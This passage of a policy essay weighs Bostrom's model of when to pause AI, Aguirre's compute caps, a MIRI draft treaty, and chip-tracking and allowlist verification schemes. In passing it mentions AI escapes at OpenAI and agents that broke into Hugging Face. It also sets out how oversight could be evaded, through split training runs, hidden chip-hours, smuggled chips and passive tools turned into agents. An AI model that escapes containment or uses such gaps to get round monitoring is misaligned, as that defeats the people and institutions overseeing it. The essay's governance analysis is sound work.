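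Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for another paper. This choice favours faster development, as he had recognised in his 2014 book, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left if it is never launched. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and if that rate never rose, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everybody, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, which is more than 40 if x is below 97%. If superintelligence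 added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a continuous rate of about 10.5%. At the start, waiting has these effects for each year of delay:

- A safer launch adds 0.105 × 0.2 × 1,400, or about 29.5 years of expected life.
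- One person in 40 dies each year before the launch, which costs 1/40 × 0.8 × 1,400 = 28 years. The others live through the year of waiting, so the net cost is 27.

Waiting is worthwhile at first. But as the risk falls, there is less left to remove, and those who die waiting miss a better prospect. Bostrom's formula puts the balance at

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate today (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls. With r = 0.105 the answer is about 19%, which the world reaches after 8.1 months. The table shows some of his waiting times, with the risk at launch worked out from the formula.

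| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The top row is hard to accept as advice. It implies that when safety research hardly works, people should go ahead despite a 69% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would not help them much before they died of something else.

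The exact dates also matter less than they seem to. In the 20% case, waiting the ideal 8.1 months instead of launching at once raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,121. The ideal wait also depends heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, it drops to zero. If extra years matter less to people who already expect a great many as well, it rises to 1.1 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

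*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. Much of the gap between that figure and Bostrom's comes from the choice of whose lives to count.

Bostrom also has a more elaborate model that supports a late pause. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, he expects a "safety windfall", a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, because researchers can examine the real system and use its help. Progress would stay fast for about another year and then slow as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.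 In some, it is worth speeding up development before AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

The windfall is a reasonable assumption, but Dickens's worry about AI that is better at capabilities than at safety applies directly to it. The plan also depends on the finished system staying harmless while researchers study it. After the escapes at OpenAI, they can't assume that keeping a model unreleased will prevent it from doing harm.

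### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which even a well-timed pause could turn out badly. Like Grace's opponents, he fears that people would see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one. But he adds that warnings can also lose credibility if everyone ignores them and nothing terrible happens. Badly drafted rules might create paperwork without reducing the danger. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret projects. An exemption for national security could shift research to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons.

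Other items on the list concern what could happen during the pause or when it ends. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the world would face its other dangers without help from better AI. Governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce the ban. The pause might also never end. If it ended after chips and algorithms had kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap, which might be riskier than steady progress.

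In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic replied that many of these dangers come from a pause that fails. The critic argued that a successful pause would cover chips and algorithms, and nobody would be cheating, and noted that governments control nuclear material without global totalitarianism. This is a fair objection, and Bostrom's list does not show that continuing development is safer. But governments can only choose to attempt a pause, so they should take into account the chance that it fails. A successful pause also carries the danger that it never ends.

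The risks of a pause depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, though he admits that present leads are short. A strict international ban would avoid the military exemption, but it could easily become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere. He sees some promise in a smaller agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

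### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom's surgical patient can refuse the operation, but if AI developers get it wrong, they kill people who never agreed to the risk.

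On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, added that if earlier generations had wanted only long and pleasant lives for themselves, they would have bet everything on slim chances of immortality. He pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, so they care about people not yet born.

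Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and wanted to see what follows from one part of a more complicated position. He also thinks the person-affecting view describes real politics less badly than the opposite view, since governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones and leave their successors large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

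One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would then wait 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. They could still expect about 1,008 years of life. This reply is more damaging than the moral objections because it accepts nearly everything else in the model and still shows that Bostrom's case for haste requires people to care almost nothing about future generations.

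His calculation also omits outcomes worse than death. The LessWrong user cousin_it thought a few powerful people might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Living for 1,400 years would be of little or no benefit to the people they dominated.

Even so, delaying AI could delay cures that would save lives. One of Bostrom's defenders compared a government that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. An opponent answered that the disease does the harm, and that patients have no right to a cure nobody has yet invented. That may matter for deciding whom to blame, but the patient still dies, and a government considering a pause should count that death as well as the deaths a failed launch would cause.

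Effective treatments for ageing might be developed without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such treatments would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years in one of his examples, but he does not estimate how likely they are without it. He suggests that less advanced AI might speed up their development, and he takes this as another reason to pause as late as possible. Someone who wants to stop now can answer that today's models would keep helping medical researchers throughout the pause, though not as well as later models might have.

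## A fixed ceiling on training computation

A compute cap would give governments the specific rule that "pause now" lacks, because the total computation in a training run, the speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run, is either over the legal limit or under it. Two detailed proposals set such limits, which differ by a factor of a thousand. One limit was higher than the computation used to train any model when its author chose it, and the other is lower than the amount used to train several models that anyone can already download.

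### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two numerical limits based on an argument in Aguirre's 2023 essay *Close the Gates*. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wants governments to forbid any AI output that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to produce, training included, and any AI system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. He roughly estimates that reaching this speed would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023. A trillion-parameter model running at this speed would write 50 million tokens a second.

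The cap on total computation limits how capable a system can become, and the cap on speed limits how fast it can act. Aguirre doubts that a chief executive could keep up with an entire staff working a hundred times faster, and a superintelligence would also be doing things its overseer could not understand.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count every computation that could have changed the output: preparing the data, training, later adjustments, and running the model to produce an answer. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, the larger model's training counts too. A model that used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training would have 10²⁶ left for any single answer, which is about 12 days of work at top speed. Trial models that a person looks at and discards do not count, however, so a company could train twenty models close to the limit and keep the best.

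Aguirre proposes that the US government first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not follow. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Any fast-linked cluster of about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. The chipmaking countries would then sign a treaty setting up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The agency could lower the cap to offset better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove that their systems were safe.

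### Tool AI, and who pays for the rest

Aguirre regards the caps as a backstop that could prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He thinks a cap as high as his probably would not prevent AI that does enormous harm without being superintelligent, so he adds a rule about what a system can do.

He thinks the worst dangers arise when a system combines three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task, including new ones) and intelligence (matching human experts). Humans have all three, so a machine that also had them could replace people entirely instead of helping them. If one property is missing, people keep a role. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, and a knowledgeable chatbot that waits for instructions leaves the decisions to its user.

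Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI". It includes narrow systems that outperform any human, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* would also let developers combine several tools into a larger system, provided people can follow what its parts are doing and still make the important decisions. If a system acts by itself, its maker should state how likely it is to fail and justify the number, as engineers do in other dangerous industries.

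Aguirre admits that curing diseases would take longer with Tool AI, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that if humanity waits until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. He overlooks the people who would die while waiting, though Tool AI would save some of them. Those deaths are central to Bostrom's case for haste. When asked whether people could manage even these tools, Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe". Criminals could use the tools to design weapons, companies could use them to manipulate customers, and many people would still lose their jobs.

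This plan would allow systems that combine all three properties if they had official approval before training and a safety case, a documented argument that bounds the risk of major harm, before release. It would ban a model regardless of its maker's safety evidence only if the model exceeded one of the two caps.

Aguirre relies on the courts until regulators are ready. A developer of AI with all three properties would face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm even if it had been careful, as the owners of wild animals must. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could claim against every company involved and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and the worst cases would be crimes. Judges could order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

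A company could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or by staying below a set amount of computation, at least ten times lower than the caps. This last exemption is hard to justify because it would cover an autonomous, general, expert-level model if the company had found a way to train it with little enough computation, and a compute cap is most likely to miss such models.

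Lawsuits also come after the harm, and after a catastrophe there might be no court to hear them. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters and that regulation has to take over. He favours starting with liability because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

### The draft treaty

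Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think much less room is left. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
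- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Models that exist when the treaty begins may stay in use, but nobody may train one further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The coalition's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

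They also limit the hardware that anyone may keep unwatched. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a site that its government had declared. Very few individuals own that much. The authors assume that each chip sustains about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would take

10²² / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

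to reach the level where monitoring starts. They would take two years to reach the ban. A hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower line by accident, and a cheat with only 16 chips would need great patience to cross the upper one. For comparison, Aguirre's checks begin at clusters about 60 times larger.

Better algorithms could still raise capability under a cap on computation, so the draft agreement also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, and improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow with monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

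### Where the caps fall

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token shows how large a model each limit allows. Assume 20 tokens of training text for each parameter, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model. A model with N parameters then takes

6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP,

and setting this equal to 10²⁴ gives N ≈ 91 billion. The last column compares each limit with the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the trillion-parameter example.

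| Limit | Whose rule | Largest model allowed | Compared with the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty: monitoring starts | 9 billion parameters | 12,000 times lower |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty: ban | 91 billion | 120 times lower |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Aguirre: registration starts | 290 billion | 12 times lower |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre: ban | 2.9 trillion | 8 times higher |

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their treaty's limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Aguirre's cap, by contrast, was 200 times the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, and more than anyone had used to train a model by March 2025.

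Developers would soon have reached Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the computation used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, a developer training with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the cap in about 17 months.

Aguirre would therefore let development continue for a while and then stop it, whereas the treaty would stop it at once and make new models start again from a smaller scale. The treaty's limit is deliberately low, partly to allow for the improvement in algorithms expected before any treaty takes effect. This provides a safety margin but requires the parties to give up more than they would under Aguirre's proposal.

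They give up less than the training limit alone implies, though, because the treaty lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025, when it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, with much more intrusive checks. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a treaty that began today might need those checks from the start.

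### Finding the chips

A cap is only as good as the count of chips behind it. The treaty's authors would look for the largest clusters first, because these could break the limit soonest and are the easiest to see. Their timetable, with the time each cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, looks like this:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach the ban | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
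| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of exactly the listed size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Clusters between the listed sizes could reach it before their deadline. One with 5,000 chips would take a little over two days, but inspectors would have until day 10 to find it. The deadlines for the smallest clusters are also inconsistent. The treaty's text gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 chips into declared sites, but in an appendix, the search for those below 100 chips is expected to last two years.

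To start the search, owners would have to report their clusters, and officials would compare the reports with the sales records of chipmakers, server companies and distributors. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips from a traceable seller. Officials could also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and pay owners to give up chips or move them to a monitored site.

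Large sites are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Such a site needs heavy transmission lines, which show up in satellite pictures, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. Some factories use similar amounts of power, so inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Satellites are much less use for finding clusters of about 1,000 chips and almost no use for clusters of 100, where the search depends on sales records, informers and undercover officers posing as chip dealers.

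Smuggled chips are a bigger worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably already reached China illegally. Even 100,000 of them in one place could exceed the treaty's limit in under three hours and Aguirre's in about four months. Satellites might well spot such a site, but a government could divide the chips among a hundred smaller sites.

New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the specialized memory they need. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. The paper concedes that China is building its own supply chain.

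The draft agreement allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. But each inspection needs the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, although the treaty exists mainly to reassure each about the other. Both are also expected to rely on their own intelligence services. The treaty forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide sites from them, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers.

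Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which puts more of the checking into the chip. Each chip would have a budget of FLOP and stop working once it was used up, unless the authorities issued a new licence. Manufacturers might add this to existing chips through a software update within a year, but a determined owner could probably defeat it. Tamper-proof modules would be harder to defeat but need several more years of research. Cloud companies would also have to check who rents large amounts of computing and why. Governments would set yearly production quotas for AI chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs.

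A counter in each chip can't detect a large training run that someone has split into many small ones. Limiting the connections between chips used to make such splitting impractical. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind, where researchers trained comparable models with roughly a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The result also casts doubt on the treaty's 16-chip threshold, which is based on the assumption that small separate clusters are nearly useless for large runs. The treaty would ban further research of this kind, but DeepMind has already published its method.

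Chips could report their own location. Aguirre describes a station that sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 kilometres away, and no software can change that limit. But this works only for chips that take part. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can refuse the update that enables it, so they want inspectors to find the chips first. The inspectors would still have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

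### Enforcing the treaty and getting it started

A country that suspects another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could act alone to sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, even in a country that had never signed. That member would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack.

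Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The threat could deter a small country, but both founding members have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either accepting an air strike on its data centres because it had agreed to the clause.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. One that threw out the inspectors would still have its chips. With 100,000 H100s it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, probably before sanctions had any effect. The proposal acknowledges that leaving chips in place shortens the breakout time, the time a country needs to build the forbidden system. It accepts this risk because destroying the chips would also end the useful work that existing models do.

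No government is ready to sign this treaty, so the draft agreement includes one possible route to it. American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries would start to track chips and develop ways to check on each other. Next they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate the caps and test the inspections only after that, and then agree to the treaty. During the halt, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and the last step of the route is to build it.

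Arms control has often grown this way, and the early steps require little sacrifice. But nothing restrains training until the treaty takes effect, and the proposal includes no dates. By its own account, delay spreads chips more widely and makes the models that escape the cap more capable.

### Computation as a stand-in for danger

Amodei understandably prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in capability, depending on their data and training methods. A cap could therefore block a harmless model if it is set low, or allow a dangerous one if it is set high.

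Advocates of a cap mostly agree. Aguirre calls total computation a "very imperfect" guide to capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing it afterwards has the same problem as company thresholds, because the dangerous model already exists by then. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that testers can only look for dangers they have thought of. These replies justify using computation to decide when to stop a run, but they don't show that either 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ is the right limit.

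Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore use tests to adjust the cap. Suppose the best models needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score on a broad set of tests, and a new one reaches it with half as much. The regulator would infer that the old cap now allows more capability, and might cut it by half. Nobody has settled which tests to use, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise.

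Someone also needs the power to lower the ceiling. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. If either refused, the ceiling would return to its previous level, and that amount of computation would allow more capable models every year.

Another gap in the treaty is that it counts only the computation used to adjust a model's parameters. Since 2024, companies have improved results by letting models work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the total. The proposal acknowledges that this could weaken the plan. Aguirre's method handles the problem better because it also counts the computation used to produce the answer. But regulators would have to trace the history of each output, which would be far harder than adding up the hours a cluster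 spent on training.

### Turning tools into agents

Critics can also doubt that a tool will stay a tool. A program can give a passive model some autonomy, without any further training, by repeatedly prompting it for the next action and carrying out the answer. Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. To prevent this, developers might deliberately train models to plan poorly or to decline questions about what to do.

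His legal definitions are a better answer. Under the rules in Keep the Future Human, a system counts as passive only if it would stay passive after modest modification, and as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous. A company therefore could not sell a capable general model as a tool and leave its customers to make it autonomous.

But definitions this strict would cover much of what companies already sell. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were neither narrow nor passive, and if they matched experts over a broad range of tasks, they had all three properties. Aguirre could accept this, since he wants such systems to need a safety case. His plan would then restrict far more of today's AI than one would expect from a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and companies would dispute the meaning of "easily" and "modest" in every case.

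The treaty hardly deals with the problem. Its list of approved methods covers training but not prompting, which means giving instructions to a finished model. The technical body would watch for new ways to get more out of old models and could lower the training limits if it found one, but lower limits would not affect models that had already improved.

### Banning research

Scientists would probably resist the ban on research more than any other part of the treaty. The ban could slow useful work in neighbouring fields, and it would forbid chip companies from designing more efficient AI chips, which is much of their business. It might also be unlawful in the United States. Since 1946 the US government has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine from describing the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case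 before the Supreme Court could decide whether that secrecy violated free speech.

Scher and colleagues dislike the ban too, and call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They defend it as necessary because, if research continued, each year's algorithms would need less computation for the same result, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be powerful enough to worry about. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A single discovery might also make the cap ineffective before anyone noticed.

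Aguirre would keep lowering the cap without restricting research. This interferes less with science and is easier to pass into law, but the cap would eventually cover the home computers that Scher and colleagues want to keep out of the system. A cap without a research ban delays superintelligence, and Aguirre presents his plan partly as a delay.

The authors think governments could enforce a ban because few people are critical to developing the most advanced models. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Most researchers want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, so a ban would drive many out of the field without any policing. The authors admit that a few people trying an entirely different approach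 on common hardware would be much harder to catch. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track scientists, though they think a handful of people controlling superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

Counting researchers made more sense in 2025 than it does now, because OpenAI's agents can already do some research tasks by themselves. The treaty would leave models like these in use, and interviews and employment records can't show what a model is working on. According to the draft agreement, it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research.

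## Allowing only verified software to run

Regulators have to keep lowering a compute cap as methods improve, and the cap does little about models that companies have already trained. Another proposal would let the world's computing power keep growing but control what the chips run. Every powerful AI chip would check each program before starting it, and would run only programs on an agreed authority's allowlist. A blocklist, which permits every program not on it, would hardly restrain AI developers, because they write new programs every day.

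Many people already own a device with this kind of restriction. An iPhone normally runs only software that Apple has signed, and games consoles work similarly. These checks stop nearly all ordinary users from running unapproved software, but hobbyists have repeatedly found ways round them on devices they own.

For AI, the authority could list the models that exist today and forbid anyone to train more. Or it could accept any program that comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. Both versions need the same machinery.

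### One program, from submission to inspection

Suppose a company wants to run an AI model in a data centre with 10,000 chips. It submits the complete program to the checker: the weights, the code that runs them, and any software that turns the model's answers into actions. If the list names existing models, the checker only has to confirm that the submitted model is one of them. If the rule requires a proof, the checker verifies the proof.

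The checker then computes the program's hash, a short string of characters that a public formula derives from the whole file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The checker signs the hash with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can confirm it. An agreement between the United States and China could require a signature from each country, so that neither could approve a program alone.

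The chip stores the public keys. Before it starts the program, it computes the hash again and compares it with the signed hash. If the two differ, or a signature is missing, the chip does not run the program.

Some of this technology already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes platform attestation, which lets outsiders verify that a chip is, for instance, a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. Confidential computing adds a sealed area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify what code is running there. But owners can leave these features off, and an allowlist needs chips that don't give them that choice.

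Finally, inspectors compare the signed records of what ran with what the chips could have done. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the records show 6.9 million hours of approved programs and 100,000 hours of idling. That leaves 200,000 hours unexplained. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second that a leading chip of 2023 sustains, the gap could hide

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP,

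which is well above the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty would start to monitor training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using power meters to estimate how much computing really took place, so that inspectors need not rely on the owner's total. If the records account for nearly all the significant work at a data centre, they also support a negative claim, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out: no large unverified run took place there. They reveal nothing about a data centre that inspectors have not found.

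### A frozen list of existing models

The simplest allowlist includes only the AI models that exist when the agreement begins. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests restricting chips to models that an international authority has approved. This would increase confidence only if it covered a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips.

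Inspectors then have to establish that the chips are running finished models and not training new ones. Researchers call this inference-only verification, and it can use several differences between running a model and training one.

Training a model sends far more data between chips than running it does. One round of corrections to a trillion-parameter model is 10¹² bytes, at one byte per parameter, while the text of a 1,000-token answer is about 4,000 bytes. Suppose inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 million bytes a second. The rack could still send 2,500 such answers every second, but one round of corrections would take 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of rounds. Methods like Google DeepMind's that cut this traffic about a hundredfold would shorten a round to 17 minutes. A limit on traffic therefore slows training but cannot prevent it.

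Each round of training also starts from the weights that the previous round produced, while inference can start from the same approved weights every time. If inspectors regularly erased the chips' memory and reloaded the approved weights, a hidden training run would keep losing its progress.

Inspectors can also repeat a piece of inference and see whether they get the same answer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system based on this check. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that passes and give inspectors only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some of the recorded work at random, and the owner must feed the original data into a sealed computer that runs the approved model again. The sealed computer reports only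 facts that both sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the answers match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to the link between a data centre and the outside world.

Random checks work well against large violations. If one run in a thousand is illegal and inspectors repeat 5,000 of them, the chance that they miss every illegal one is

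0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

If only one run in a million is illegal, spot checks have a 99.5% chance of missing it. Since training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, spot checks are much better suited to enforcing a ban on training than a ban on asking a model certain questions.

The inspectors don't have to catch every violation. Cankaya assumes that a government would want to cheat secretly, and that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If the expected gain is 10 and the loss is 100, a detection rate above 10% is enough. But a government that expected superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of any penalty might not care about getting caught.

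### Whether inference-only verification is ready

Estimates of when this could work differ by several years. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their plan needs purpose-built hardware in data centres and at least one data centre that both sides have verified and trust with confidential calculations. They made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites and that algorithms may improve fast.

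Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic. It describes a proposed American-Chinese agreement whose monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify immediately or in the near future. Verifying that division is an easier task, though. Cankaya thinks that knowing only the overall division is not enough to catch a secret project, and wants evidence that can identify every run.

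By 2026 the field had reached the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes researchers still developing the basic components. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya appeals for cryptographers, chip engineers and specialists in high-speed trading hardware, and writes that a single person with the right skills can make a difference, which shows how few people are working on the problem.

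Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### What approved models can still do

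Freezing the list fixes each model's weights. As under the draft treaty, people could still get more out of a listed model by giving it better tools and instructions or more time for each answer. They could also run more copies of it as computing power grew. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of computation falls 30% a year. At that rate, the same money could run about six times as many copies after five years.

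Those copies could do AI research, as OpenAI's agents already do in part. During the freeze, nobody could use the better algorithms and chip designs they found to train a model. But the first country to leave the agreement could use all of them at once.

The parties could restrict uses as well as models. Cankaya includes a list of forbidden uses among the rules governments might agree on, and considers secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Research on better training methods can look like ordinary programming, especially when somebody divides it into small tasks. The parties could also approve both the model and the software around it, which would stop people from adding new tools inside the data centre. But people could still use the model's answers in programs on ordinary computers elsewhere.

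### Changing the list

If the list never changed, no fault in the listed software could be fixed, because even a security fix changes the hash and needs a new signature. Once the parties start approving changes, they have to agree on what counts as safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verifying agreements warns that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage and that capabilities are improving faster than testers can measure them.

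The parties also have reasons to disagree. Each country would prefer tests that its own models pass easily. They could require every model to pass both countries' tests, but a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer in general. The two governments may also want different things from a safe model, especially in how it discusses politics.

If both countries have to sign changes to the allowlist, a disagreement leaves the list as it was and keeps new models out. This makes the frozen list sturdier than the ceiling in the draft treaty, where an emergency cut lapses after 30 days unless both founders agree to keep it. But deadlock would also keep out safer models, so pressure to abandon the list would grow with every good model left off it.

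### Programs that carry their own proof

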